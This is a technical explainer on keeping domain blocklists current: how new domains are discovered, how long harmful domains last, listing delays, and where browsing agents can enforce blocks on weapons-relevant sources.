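# Keeping domain blocklists current against new and fast-changing domains

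## How domains, blocklists and feeds work

A domain blocklist is a list of domains or web addresses that software refuses to open or warns about. Browsers, mail filters and company networks use blocklists against phishing (fake pages that trick visitors into giving up passwords or money), malware and spam. Operators often build their lists from feeds, which are regularly updated streams of entries. They have to keep updating the lists because the listed sites move, close or reappear under new names.

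Most of what is known about keeping domain blocklists current comes from computer security, and much of it concerns three services. Google Safe Browsing lets programs check web addresses against lists of unsafe pages. Google's *Overview* describes these lists as constantly updated. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and related abuse, publishes a Domain Blocklist. According to Spamhaus' *Domain Blocklist (DBL)*, the list includes any domain with signs of spam or malicious activity. URLhaus, a project of the Swiss organisation abuse.ch, collects and shares web addresses that criminals use to distribute malware.

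Security lists like these target sites that often last minutes to days. A list of weapons-relevant sources, meaning sites whose technical content could materially help someone make or use a weapon, may have to cover more pages that stay in place for years. Anyone building such a list to keep browsing agents (AI systems that search the web and open pages to carry out a task) away from those sources needs to test each security practice against that mix of short-lived and long-lived pages before adopting it.

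### From registration to expiry

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the distributed directory that turns a name such as example.com into the numerical internet address of a server. Hoffman and Fujiwara (2024), in *DNS Terminology*, define the parties involved in registering a name. The registrant is the person or organisation that holds the name. The registry manages all names under one ending, such as .com, and decides what goes into that ending's zone, the data that makes its names work. The registrar takes the registrant's order and passes it to the registry.

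When someone buys a new domain name, the registry creates a registration record. Anyone can look up that record through the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), the successor to WHOIS, to see the registration date, registrar and domain status. The buyer's identity is usually hidden for privacy. More importantly for blocklists, a query has to include the domain name, so people can use RDAP to confirm that a suspicious domain is two hours old, but not to discover domains they have never heard of.

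For that, list operators turn to the zone, a registry's list of all active domains under one ending. Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (2024) found in *DarkDNS* that registries update the .com and .net zones about every 60 seconds and those of most other generic endings every 15 to 30 minutes. Outsiders see these changes much later. They can apply to download a copy of the list, called the zone file, from a service run by ICANN, the body that coordinates the naming system. According to ICANN's *What are zone data and zone files?*, the daily collection starts at midnight UTC and the files are ready after 06:00. A name added just after one collection can therefore wait 24 hours for the next and up to six more for publication. If the registry deletes the name before the next collection, it never appears in the files. The service also doesn't cover every ending, because the duty to share zone files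 does not bind country-code endings such as .uk or .de, according to ICANN's *About Zone File Access* (2013).

Next the new owner will probably want a certificate, the file that lets browsers open an encrypted connection to the site. According to the Certificate Transparency project, a certificate authority first checks that the applicant has a right to the name, then prepares a preliminary certificate and sends it to several public logs, from which nobody can delete entries. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry within a set period, usually 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two timestamps, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to log the certificates they issue.

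A Certificate Transparency log thus reveals new names as a by-product. It often also reveals host names that the owner creates under the registered domain, such as files.example.com, which a zone file generally omits. *DomainLynx* (2024), a system for detecting domains that imitate known brands, reads certificate logs alongside zone files partly for this reason. The logs omit sites that have no certificate. Sommese and colleagues also found new certificates for domains that no longer existed. These can be issued because a certificate authority may reuse an earlier check of the owner's rights for up to 398 days.

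When someone visits a domain, their device asks a resolver, a server that finds addresses for its users, and the resolver asks the name servers responsible for the domain. Some organisations store the answers that pass through their part of the network. These records, called passive DNS, show when a name first appeared and where it pointed at the time, but only if someone looked it up where a collector keeps records. People easily confuse newly observed domains with newly registered ones. A newly registered domain was registered recently, usually within a window of 1 to about 30 days that the list's operator sets. A newly observed domain has appeared in the collector's traffic for the first time, though it may be ten years old.

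The first visit leaves no public record. The full web address is available to the site, the visitor's software and any filter that software uses, but an encrypted connection hides it from the network in between. Up to this point, an outsider has gathered information only about the domain name and the machines behind it. A person or program has to open the page to learn what it contains.

A domain may end its life by suspension. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* explains the two codes involved: a registrar sets clientHold and a registry sets serverHold, and under either one the name stops working. RDAP shows the code to anyone who asks, though not the reason for it. Afnic, the French registry, gives the example of a commercial dispute between a registrar and its customer, so a suspended domain was not necessarily a harmful one. (List operators use the word "hold" for something else, a temporary block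 on a domain that is too new for anyone to have judged.)

Expiry is slower. The *Q27 Life Cycle Diagram*, from an application to run a new domain ending, shows a grace period of up to 30 days, when the name may still be in the zone file. The name is then out of the zone for 30 days, during which the old owner can recover it, and is released five days later. After 65 days at most, anyone can register the name again. The new owner may have no connection with the old one, so a blocklist entry that outlasts the change can become a false positive, meaning that it blocks a harmless domain.

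### From discovery to removal

A blocklist entry starts when someone reports a page or a program picks out a suspicious name. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, its automated system applies a large set of rules to a large portion of the world's email and the domains in it, and makes most of the listing decisions. A domain has to match several criteria to be listed, and researchers add or remove entries by hand where necessary. Spamhaus does not publish the criteria, presumably so that spammers cannot adapt to them. Automation suits spam because sending patterns reveal who is sending it. It is less clear that a rule could determine whether a technical text would help someone build a weapon, because that depends on what the text says and how much it adds to what is freely known.

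Once the operator has decided to list a domain, the entry has to reach the list's users. Spamhaus publishes its Domain Blocklist as a DNS zone, with more than 80 servers around the world answering queries. To check example.com, a mail filter looks up example.com.dbl.spamhaus.org. The answer 127.0.1.2 marks a spam domain, 127.0.1.4 a phishing domain and 127.0.1.5 a malware domain, while "no such name" means the domain is not on the list.

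Other software downloads a copy of the list and checks requests against that copy. This is fast and doesn't require a query for every page, but protection is only as current as the last update, as Google's *How To Guides* warn. The time between two downloads is called the poll interval.

Removals reach users by the same path as new entries. Most Spamhaus entries expire once the activity behind them stops, and a domain's owner can request earlier removal for free. After Spamhaus approves a request, removal should take a few minutes, but some users' systems keep the entry for up to 24 hours. New entries probably reach those systems late too, because a copy that still contains entries deleted yesterday is likely to lack those added yesterday.

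Each step takes time and the times add up. The listing delay, which runs from the moment a harmful domain goes live to the moment software blocks it where a visit would happen, is a sum:

listing delay = discovery + review + publication + delivery

When software downloads the list, a new entry waits half a poll interval on average, and at most a full interval, to be delivered. Suppose an operator finds a site three hours after launch, spends an hour reviewing it and half an hour publishing the entry, and browsers download the list once an hour. The average delay from launch to delivery is 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 hours. Cutting the poll interval to five minutes would save less than half an hour, while finding the site in half the time would save an hour and a half.

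A delay matters more when a site is short-lived. If the delay is D and the site stays up for a time L, the list covers 1 − D/L of that time, or none of it if D is longer than L. With a delay of five hours, a site that stays up for six is unblocked for five of them, and over half of the short-lived domains that Sommese and colleagues confirmed lasted less than six hours. If a page stays up for two years, a list with a delay of a full day still covers more than 99.8 per cent of that time. The formula measures hours rather than visits, so it overstates the protection when most victims arrive soon after launch. Even so, a weapons-relevant list may not need to be updated as quickly as a phishing list if its targets last longer, which would have to be measured.

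### Blocking a domain, a host name or a page

The operator also has to decide how much an entry should cover. Suppose that one harmful page sits at files.example.com/docs/page.html.

| Entry | What it blocks | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| example.com | Every host name and page under the domain | Nothing under the domain |
| files.example.com | Every page on that host | www.example.com and the domain's other hosts |
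| files.example.com/docs/page.html | The one page | Everything else, including a copy of the page at another address |

Spamhaus normally lists the whole domain, so a query for any host name under it returns a listing. When criminals have broken into a legitimate site, Spamhaus lists only the host name, so the rest of the domain stays unlisted. It never lists the path to a single page.

Safe Browsing can block individual pages, and Google's *URLs and Hashing* describes how. The software first rewrites the address in a standard form, since people can write the same address in many ways, with capital letters, doubled slashes or coded characters. It then combines up to five versions of the host name with up to six versions of the path and checks the list for each of the resulting combinations, at most 30. The page in the example has two host versions (files.example.com and example.com) and three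 path versions (/docs/page.html, /docs/ and /), which makes six combinations, and an entry for any of them blocks the page. An older Google note, *SafeBrowsing Design*, explains that the system matches patterns as well as exact addresses because an attacker can evade a list of single pages by putting the same harmful page at many addresses on one site.

The registered part of a domain name is not always obvious. In example.co.uk it is the whole name, because co.uk is a public suffix, a domain under which other people can register their own names. Hoffman and Fujiwara note that nothing in a name shows whether it is a public suffix, and software usually consults a list that Mozilla maintains. An operator who listed co.uk as an ordinary domain would block every business under it. The same problem arises with hosting platforms that give each customer a folder or host name under one shared domain.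 An entry for the shared domain blocks every customer, while an entry for a single page stops working as soon as the customer renames the file.

### Where software can check a request

An enforcement point is where software compares a request with the list, and some enforcement points receive only part of the address. A DNS resolver, for example, handles only host names. Magnusson (2024), in *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components*, describes the usual mechanism, the response policy zone. An administrator loads rules into the resolver, which compares queries and answers with them and returns a "blocked" or redirected reply when one matches. One resolver can protect every program that relies on it, but it cannot block a harmful page without also blocking harmless pages on the same host. In a 2021 study that Magnusson reviews, Fejrskov and colleagues found that many of the connections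 a DNS blocklist would stop were potentially benign, for instance because the server hosted good and bad sites together.

A browser has access to the full address and any redirects leading to it. WebView, the Chromium component that displays web pages inside Android apps, shows a warning for the most severe threat in that chain.

For a browsing agent, the checks can start earlier, at the search results. A search tool returns titles, addresses and excerpts, and the excerpts may contain material the blocklist is meant to keep from the model, so a filter has to remove listed results before the model reads them. The tool that fetches pages also needs to check every address it receives, because the agent can get addresses from the user, from links on other pages or from the model's training as well as from search.

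Tools that fetch pages also need to check redirects. A server can respond with a different address instead of a page, and many tools follow it automatically, so checking only the first address would miss the destination. *How OpenAI Prevents URL-Based Data Exfiltration in ChatGPT AI Agents* reports that OpenAI considered lists of approved sites insufficient for agents because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

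OpenAI already runs checks at some of these points for another purpose. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) deals with attacks in which the requested address carries private data out of a conversation. The resulting safeguard, Safe Url, covers navigations in the Atlas browser and searches and navigations in the Deep Research tool, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. Safe Url detects leaking data, not hazardous content, but a blocklist lookup could run at the same points.

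A check on live fetches would still miss some requests. A search provider may return a stored copy of a page, so the agent's machine never contacts the original site and no resolver on its network looks up the domain. The tool then has to check the address of the original page. An agent that can run its own code may also download a page without the fetch tool. In that case, the resolver or a gateway that carries all of the agent's traffic has to do the blocking.

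## How long harmful domains last and how late lists catch them

How often a blocklist needs updating depends on churn, the rate at which its targets appear, move and disappear. Published estimates of how long harmful domains last range from half an hour to several months, and estimates of how late blocklists catch them vary even more. Much of this variation arises because researchers measure between different start and end events. An operator needs to know what a figure measures before basing an update schedule on it.

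### Three intervals that are hard to observe

A domain's lifetime runs from its registration to its removal from the registry's zone. Researchers can measure it from archived zone files, but those files don't record what the sites contained. A phishing page may be gone after a day while the name stays registered for a year. Registrars delete some domains because a blocklist flagged them, so a short lifetime may reflect a quick response by defenders more than the attacker's plans. Sometimes a domain outlives the harm because a security company has redirected its traffic to a safe server, known as a sinkhole. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on fraudulent text messages, warns that researchers may mistake a sinkhole page for the attack.

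The time from registration to first harmful use is harder to measure, because usually only the attacker knows when the harmful use began. Researchers substitute an event they can record, such as the first lookup in passive DNS, the first spam message or the first victim's visit. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, cite a 2011 study by Hao, Feamster and Pandrangi in which 55 per cent of malicious domains first appeared in spam campaigns more than a day after registration. For a compromised domain (a legitimate one that criminals have broken into), the interval can be many years and is unrelated to the attack.

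Researchers can measure listing delay only for sites that a list eventually includes, so a list that misses all the best-hidden sites can still have a short average delay. Some studies also start measuring uptime late. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains, counts uptime from when a blocklist adds the address, and some of its sites were already down at the first scan.

### How long the domains last

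In *The modality of mortality in domain names*, Foremski and Vixie (2018) followed 23.8 million domains from their first appearance in passive DNS. They checked each domain 20 times over about a week, at intervals that grew from 17 minutes to 19 hours. Each check queried the registry's servers and the domain's own name servers to see whether the name still existed, and looked it up in three blocklists, including Spamhaus's. They counted a domain as dead once either set of servers reported that it did not exist or a blocklist included it.

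After a week, 9.3 per cent of the domains had died, at a median age of 4 hours and 16 minutes. Other writers have overstated this result. Over 90 per cent of the domains were still alive after seven days, but Sommese and colleagues, for example, cite the result as showing that most newly observed domains become inactive after four hours.

Most of the domains counted as dead were counted because a blocklist had listed them. Blocklisting was the first cause of death for 6.7 per cent of all the new domains, compared with 2.5 per cent for deletion at the registry level and 0.2 per cent for action by the companies hosting the domains' DNS. The four-hour median therefore reflects how fast blocklists reacted more than how long attackers meant to use the domains. Where deletion at the registry came first, the median was 76 hours. The three blocklists also missed 26 per cent of the domains that registries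 or registrars deleted during the week. Deletion doesn't always prove abuse, so this figure is only a rough guide to how many harmful domains the lists missed.

In *Domain Name Lifetimes*, Affinito, Sommese and colleagues (2022) used zone files to reconstruct the lifetimes of domains under ten large domain endings from 2011 to early 2021. They compared those from 2018 onwards with daily copies of Spamhaus's list. After Spamhaus listed a domain, the median time until it left the zone was 13 days under .xyz, 379 days under .com and 387 days under .top. An unrenewed domain typically disappears after about 410 days, a year plus a grace period, so many of the listed .com and .top domains probably just expired. An operator therefore can't count on a domain under those two endings being deleted because it was detected.

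Affinito and colleagues counted only lifetimes that began and ended within their data, which leaves out the domains that lasted longest. They found that only 24 per cent of lifetimes shorter than a year involved a domain on Spamhaus's list. A country-code registry told them that the remaining short-lived domains were also due to abuse. If that holds for the short-lived domains they studied, the list contained about a quarter of the abusive ones.

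Survival analysis keeps long-lived domains in the calculation by counting a domain that is still up when the study ends as having lasted at least that long. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) applied the method to 5,854 domains from text-message scams and found a median lifetime of 118 days. Scammers re-register and reuse the same names, so a domain's measured lifetime can span several campaigns. The 2026 review of text-message phishing nevertheless repeats, citing a 2020 paper, that phishing domains often survive for less than 24 hours before someone blocks them.

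### How late the lists are

In the largest recent study of detection times, Lim and colleagues collected 690,502 phishing domains between July 2021 and October 2024, most of them from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that pools phishing reports. The median detection time for APWG's list was 42.4 days and the mean was 277.3 days. These times are measured from registration, so they include any period when the domain sat unused or hosted a legitimate business, and can overstate how long phishing sites run unnoticed. If criminals broke into a bakery's ten-year-old website and APWG listed it within hours, its detection time would be recorded as ten years.

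The median was 16.3 days for domains that attackers had registered themselves and 86 days for compromised ones. The researchers separated the two groups mostly by name. They classed a domain as maliciously registered if it contained or imitated a brand name, looked random, or belonged to a batch of similar names, and they treated the rest as compromised. A phishing domain that an attacker had registered using ordinary words would be counted as compromised, so the 86-day figure probably mixes both kinds.

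The differences between imitated brands were larger still, with a median of 1.4 days for sites imitating the US Postal Service and 440.4 days for those imitating Microsoft. Lim and colleagues suggest that closer monitoring or simpler tactics may explain the quick detections. The share of domains that attackers registered themselves probably matters too, since it was 90 per cent for the Postal Service but only 51 per cent for Microsoft.

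The study also ranks APWG ahead of six other lists, four of which lagged it by a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days. That comparison is weak because the researchers collected APWG's entries from July 2021 but the other lists' only from May 2024, so if APWG listed a domain in 2022, the data could only show the other lists adding it late.

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured detection delay from the start of phishing attacks by tracking victims' visits. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the company they imitate, so that company's server logs record the visits. Working with a large financial company, the researchers logged 4.8 million victims over a year. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings peaked seven hours later, when the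 average campaign had five hours left. The method misses pages that copy everything to their own server, and it covered 39.1 per cent of the known phishing host names aimed at the company.

Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020), in *PhishTime*, measured a shorter part of the delay by experiment. With PayPal's permission, they put up 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal pages over nine months and reported them to the blocklists behind the major browsers. Simple pages were listed in as little as 55 minutes on average. Pages with evasive features that criminals commonly use, such as a shortened link that redirects the visitor, took up to 2 hours and 58 minutes and were up to 19 per cent less likely to be listed. Some pages that used more advanced scripts were never listed.

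The researchers reported the pages themselves, so these times don't include how long it takes someone to find a page. Real campaigns went undetected for nine hours on average, so probably no one had reported them for much of that time.

*Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tracked when 16 security-data providers published the internet addresses and domains linked to attacks on six critical software flaws from 2023. The first entries appeared 2 to 30 days after a flaw was publicly announced. For a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer program, the first batch came after 30 days and contained 44 per cent of the 149 addresses the providers eventually published. Five days later they had published 98 per cent, and the last few addresses took another 24 days.

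Kodituwakku and colleagues compare this pattern to an epidemic, with a slow start, a surge and a long tail. They have only six cases, and in three of them the first batch already held more than two thirds of the final total. In the other three it held less than half, which suggests that an operator who searches once, just after a new threat becomes public, will miss a good part of the relevant entries. The study doesn't measure how long the domains lasted or count attacks that no provider noticed.

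### Why hours and weeks can both be right

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oest and colleagues, *PhishTime* | Report to the blocklists | Listing | Means from 55 minutes to 2 hours 58 minutes |
| Foremski and Vixie | First lookup in passive DNS | Listing or deletion within a week | Median 4 hours 16 minutes |
| Oest and colleagues, *Sunrise to Sunset* | First victim's visit | Detection | Mean 9 hours |
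| Lim and colleagues | Registration | Listing by APWG | Median 42.4 days |
| Affinito and colleagues | Listing by Spamhaus | Removal from the zone | Medians from 13 days (.xyz) to 387 days (.top) |

A single domain could produce figures as different as those in this table, depending on which interval is measured. Suppose a criminal registers a domain on 1 March and leaves it unused until 9 a.m. on 10 April, when he sends out phishing emails. A blocklist adds the site at 1 p.m. that day, and the registration expires the following spring. The listing delay is four hours, the time from registration to detection is 40 days, and the lifetime is about a year.

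The choice of average also matters. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* cites an earlier study in which the mean lifetime was 12.2 days but the median was only 0.53 hours, or about 32 minutes, because a minority of domains lasted long enough to raise the mean. An operator who planned around the mean would be too slow for most of these domains, but the median alone doesn't show how long the longest-lived ones stayed up.

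### From lifetimes to missed visits

The earlier formula, 1 − D/L, gives the protected share of one site's life, where D is the delay and L the time the site stays up. A list covers many sites with different lifetimes, and a simple model extends the formula to them. It makes three assumptions:

- Lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean m. A site is then equally likely to disappear in the next hour however old it is, and the share of sites still up at age t is exp(−t/m).
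- Visits arrive evenly, at v per hour, for as long as a site is up.
- The list blocks every site after the same total delay D, counted from the moment the harmful content goes live.

A site receives v × m visits on average over its life. The list can block only those that come after age D. Adding up the visits to sites still standing at each later age gives

blocked visits = v × ∫ exp(−t/m) dt, from D to infinity = v × m × exp(−D/m)

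Dividing by the total, v × m, leaves exp(−D/m) as the share blocked, so

share of exposure missed = 1 − exp(−D/m)

Only the ratio of the delay to the mean lifetime matters.

| Mean lifetime (m) | Total delay (D) | Exposure missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 95% |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 4% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 63% |
| 2 years | 24 hours | 0.14% |

Under these assumptions, the same expression gives the share of sites that are gone before their entry arrives. Conditions close to those in the first row are plausible. Half the domains in the earlier study quoted in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* were gone within 32 minutes, while the test pages that Oest and colleagues reported in *PhishTime* took, at best, an average of 55 minutes to reach the lists.

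An operator can also rearrange the formula to find the longest total delay that keeps the missed share within a limit s, which is D = −m × ln(1 − s). For a limit of 5 per cent, the delay can be up to 31 seconds if sites last ten minutes on average, 74 minutes if they last a day and 37 days if they last two years. A small team could plausibly meet the 37-day limit, but no process that includes a human reviewer will meet the 31-second one.

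### Where the assumptions fail

Real lifetimes vary more than an exponential distribution would predict. Foremski and Vixie thought the timing of blocklist deaths looked exponential, but their chart shows intervals of 17 minutes and 19 hours at the same width. In their combined figures, the median time to death is 4 hours and 16 minutes. An exponential distribution with that median would put about 2 per cent of deaths after the first day, but they found about 37 per cent.

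The likely reason is that several populations are mixed together, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose half the sites on a list last an hour on average, the other half last two years, and the delay is 24 hours. The overall mean is about a year, so the formula gives a missed share of 0.3 per cent. Yet nearly all the one-hour sites are gone before the list includes them. If every site attracts the same total number of visitors, the list misses half of all visits. The operator needs to apply the formula to each group separately.

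In *Sunrise to Sunset*, the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours and was detected after nine, or 43 per cent of the way through. By then, 62 per cent of the visits had happened, so visits were concentrated early. The comparison is rough because a few big campaigns dominate the visits: the largest 10 per cent of attacks accounted for 89 per cent of victims, and some stayed online for as long as nine months. Detecting one of those late may do more harm than missing many small sites. Visits by browsing agents may follow another pattern, since an agent usually finds pages through search and links rather than mass emails. The phishing pattern should therefore be checked before it is applied to agents.

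Using a single value for D creates two further problems. Delays vary, and putting their average into the formula overstates the loss. If sites last 24 hours on average and the list catches half of them after one hour and half after 47, the mean delay is 24 hours and the formula gives 63 per cent missed, but calculating the two halves separately gives 45 per cent. The formula also understates the loss by ignoring sites that the list never catches. If the list eventually includes a share c of all sites, the missed share becomes 1 − c × exp(−D/m). With c at 80 per cent, a mean lifetime of 24 hours and a delay of one hour, the list misses 23 per cent of exposure. Cutting the delay to zero would only reduce this to 20 per cent, so the operator would gain more by finding the missing sites.

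Listing a domain can also shorten its lifetime. When registrars delete phishing domains soon after detection, the observed mean lifetime is shorter than it would have been without the list. Applying that mean to a list of pages that no registrar would delete underestimates how long those pages last.

The table's estimate of 0.14 per cent for long-lived pages is weak because it assumes that someone finds, reviews and blocks a page within a day of its going up. If discovery alone takes 90 days, the missed share for pages with a two-year mean lifetime rises to about 12 per cent. The model also treats all visits as equally harmful, which is reasonable for phishing because each visitor is a separate potential victim. But a single visit to a technical document may be enough for the reader to get everything in it.

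### Measuring churn for a new list

An operator starting a new list can measure m and D on a sample of its own targets. The sample should consist of pages that have just appeared, because a survey of pages online today greatly over-represents long-lived ones. If two pages go up every day, one lasting a day and the other two years, a survey on any date will find about 730 long-lived pages for each short-lived one. Some of the sample should come from sources that don't feed the list, since otherwise the operator learns nothing about the pages the list misses.

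For each page, the operator records the domain's registration date, the earliest evidence of the harmful content, when it was discovered, when it was blocked, and the last check that found it still there. The checks should be frequent at first and then further apart, as Foremski and Vixie's were. They have to test the content, because a domain can still respond after it has passed to a sinkhole or a new owner. If the same content appears at another address, the operator should record a move, because the source is still available even though the old entry no longer blocks it.

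Pages still online at the end of the observation period stay in the calculation. Under the exponential model, the estimate of m is the total time all pages were observed online, divided by the number that disappeared. With 200 pages and a true mean of two years, about 44 would disappear within six months. That would be enough to estimate m to within roughly 30 per cent and to distinguish pages that last years from pages that last days. A 30 per cent error would shift the 37-day limit by about 11 days.

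## Finding new domains soon after registration

Finding new domains is the first part of the listing delay, and the number of them makes it difficult. In *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, the consultancy Interisle (2026) counted 85 million domains created in 2025 under generic endings such as .com and .top, or about 233,000 a day. By mid-May 2026, 10 per cent of them had appeared on blocklists. No team could review that many sites, so operators need sources that reveal new names quickly and a way to select the few worth reviewing.

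### Where new names come from

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Daily zone files | Every name active at collection time under the participating endings | Names deleted between collections, and most country-code endings |
| Certificate Transparency logs | Names with a new certificate, often within an hour of registration | Names that have no certificate yet |
| Passive DNS | Names that someone has looked up where a collector keeps records | Names without visitors, or with visitors elsewhere |
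| Spam traps and user reports | Full addresses already in use against people | Anything that nobody has sent to a trap or reported |
| Expansion from a known bad site | Names that share its servers, certificates or page templates | Sites with separate infrastructure |

An operator can find new names in zone files by comparing today's file with yesterday's. This works even for a domain that has no certificate and no visitors. Coverage of country-code endings is still incomplete, according to *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026), a study of records that outlive their domains. This gap may matter less for common abuse, since Interisle reports that about 82 per cent of blocklisted domains are under generic endings. But that share could be high partly because domains under country-code endings are harder to discover.

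Certificate logs fill some of the gap. An earlier study cited by Sommese and colleagues found more than half of the domains under several country-code endings in these logs. *Updates to Domainname API* (Ullrich, 2025) describes a free list of new domains that the security-training institute SANS updates hourly, partly from certificate logs. An old domain can appear on the list as new when its owner gets a fresh certificate. Ullrich advises against using the list as a blocklist and suggests using it as context for other records.

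Passive DNS detects a new domain only once the domain receives traffic, so detection times vary. *MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful domains first appeared in passive DNS an average of two days after registration, compared with ten days for harmless ones. Coverage is also incomplete, as *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) found no internet address for 11.9 per cent of the 1.52 million malicious domains it looked up in a large commercial passive DNS database.

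Passive DNS also produces far more names than registration data. *DomainDynamics* (2024), a system that tracks a domain's risk over its life, collected 55.57 million newly resolved names over 28 days in 2022, but only 3.86 million newly registered ones.

A spam trap is an email address that no person uses, so every message it receives is unsolicited and every link in those messages is worth checking. Traps and user reports only work once an attack has begun, but they supply the full URL of a page, which zone files and certificate logs never contain.

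### What certificate logs add to zone files

Sommese and colleagues wanted to know how many domains appear and vanish between two daily zone files. Their method has five steps:

1. They took the latest zone files and watched a live stream of new certificates, discarding every name already in the files. The rest were candidates for new registrations.
2. They looked up each candidate in RDAP to get its registration time and registrar.
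3. For 48 hours they queried the domain's DNS records every ten minutes. They sent some of these queries straight to the registry's servers, which show most reliably whether a name still exists.
4. They checked that the registration time and the certificate time were within 24 hours of each other.
5. They classed a new domain as transient if it never appeared in any zone file, allowing three extra days at each end for files that came out late.

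From November 2023 to January 2024, the method found 6.8 million domain names before they appeared in the zone files, equal to 42 per cent of the new names in those files. The other 58 per cent had not obtained a certificate soon enough to be found first. Among the ten top-level domains with the most detections, the share ranged from 34 per cent under .site to 83 per cent under .bond.

Half of the detected domains were found within 45 minutes of registration, and about 30 per cent within 15 minutes. These figures cover only domains that got a certificate early. The method found roughly a fifth of all new registrations within 45 minutes.

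About 1 per cent of the detected names (68,042) never appeared in a zone file. RDAP returned no record for about a third of these. Nearly all the names without a record had existed before, so many were probably deleted domains that had still received a new certificate. After removing the names without a record and those with older registration dates, the researchers had 42,358 confirmed transient domains, more than half of which were gone within six hours.

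Two large registrars told the researchers privately that nearly all deletions this early are due to abuse, suspended accounts or credit card fraud. Registrars may therefore have deleted some transient domains before the buyers could use them to harm anyone.

The method still misses most transient domains, at least under .nl, the Dutch ending. The .nl registry gave the researchers its own records for the same three months. The records listed 334 domains that came and went between snapshots, and the method had found 99 of them, or 30 per cent. If the method missed the same share elsewhere, the true number of transient domains would be about 143,000 rather than 42,358. This estimate is loose because buyers of .nl domains may obtain certificates at a different rate from other buyers.

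The researchers also compared one day of their results, 9 May 2024, with a commercial feed that DomainTools builds from passive DNS. The feed contained about 5 per cent more new domains, but the two sources had only about 60 per cent in common. They overlapped even less for transient domains, where both sources found only a third of the 855 that either one found. By these figures, an operator using both would get about 40 per cent more transient domains than from the commercial feed alone. The researchers expect that the two together would still leave a large gap in coverage.

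### Why the lists caught one group in time and missed the other

Sommese and colleagues checked ten blocklists every day until the end of April 2024 to see whether any had included the domains that registrars deleted early. They compared the transient domains with 555,491 others that lasted long enough to appear in a zone file but were gone before February.

| | Transient domains | Other early deletions |
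|---|---|---|
| Number of domains | 42,358 | 555,491 |
| On at least one blocklist | 5% | 6.6% |
| Of those, listed before registration | 1% | 3% |
| Of those, listed while active | 5% | 92% |
| Of those, listed after deletion | 94% | 5% |

(The paper describes the 92 per cent as active "when we detected them". This most likely means that they were active when a blocklist added them, because the other two categories are listings before registration and after deletion.)

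The lists flagged a similar share of both groups, so the contrast is mainly in timing. A transient domain lasts less than a day, which leaves little time for detection when the average detection time in *Sunrise to Sunset* was nine hours. The other domains could stay up for up to three months, which gave the lists time to catch them. Where a registrar acted on a blocklist entry, the listing also necessarily came before the registrar's action.

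The researchers checked the lists only once a day, so they may have counted some domains as listed after deletion when they were listed a few hours before it. The 94 per cent could therefore be somewhat too high. Blocklists never flagged about 95 per cent of the transient domains, but nobody knows how many of those should have been listed and how many were bought with a stolen card and never used.

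### Why the registries' fast feed ended

A registry knows about a new domain immediately, so the most complete solution would be for registries to share each change as they make it. Verisign, which runs .com and .net, once did this.

In 2004 Verisign began updating the .com and .net servers within minutes, rather than taking up to 12 hours. In its notice to network operators, *VeriSign's rapid DNS updates in .com/.net*, the company said it would still publish the zone files only twice a day. According to Verisign's later application, which Sommese and colleagues reproduce, phishers exploited this gap by changing a domain's name servers just after one publication and changing them back before the next.

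In March 2007, Verisign applied to sell anyone with access to the zone files a feed of changes, updated every five minutes. ICANN's *Proposal #2007003, DNS Update Service* (2007) records that registrars and companies working on brand monitoring, fraud protection and anti-phishing had expressed interest. In the application, Verisign claimed that people had tried to "poke holes" in the idea and found no apparent way to misuse it.

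Verisign's feed made a new domain public before its owner had time to set up protection, and Sommese and colleagues report that attackers, including spammers, exploited this short window. Verisign ended the service over such abuse. The researchers want registries to bring it back only for approved users, such as network operators, police and researchers. They cite ICANN's zone file service as evidence that registries can share sensitive data under controls. Vetting users would reduce the abuse, but it would also exclude small blocklist operators who could not get approval.

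In an October 2024 talk, Sommese and colleagues described DNS Transparency, a related proposal that would let outsiders monitor changes to zones. The proposal was many years old, and nobody had deployed it at the time. Their own certificate-based feed, ZoneStream, is now public. Researchers used it for *Zombies in Alternate Realities* to collect certificates for 23.6 million newly registered domains between October 2025 and April 2026, but they still had to rely on zone files and certificate logs.

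### Working outwards from a known bad site

Attackers often reuse infrastructure and tools, so a blocklist operator can identify likely threats among new domains by tracing their links to a confirmed malicious site. The operator can look up the site's IP address in passive DNS and list the other domains at that address. The operator can also check the site's certificate, which can cover several domains, and search for pages with the same template, since criminals often build many sites from one phishing kit.

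Deniz and colleagues measured this reuse and found that over 80 per cent of the internet addresses hosting malicious domains on a given day had also hosted them in the previous week. In a sample of domains near such addresses, 6.3 per cent were malicious, compared with 0.2 per cent in passive DNS generally. Proximity is therefore a useful clue, but an operator who blocked every nearby domain would block about 15 with no known link to abuse for each malicious one.

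Their system, MANTIS, tries to separate the two. Each day it starts with about 3,000 new malicious domains from VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from more than 90 security scanners. It finds the IP addresses of those domains, up to 200 recent domains at each address, and the other addresses those domains use. A graph neural network, which learns from the connections between items as well as the features of each one, then scores the domains. The features include the wording of the name, the number of IP addresses behind it and how often people look it up. Models that used only the connections flagged at least 12.8 per cent of harmless domains. The model they chose, which also used names and hosting data, flagged 1.2 per cent at the same standard threshold.

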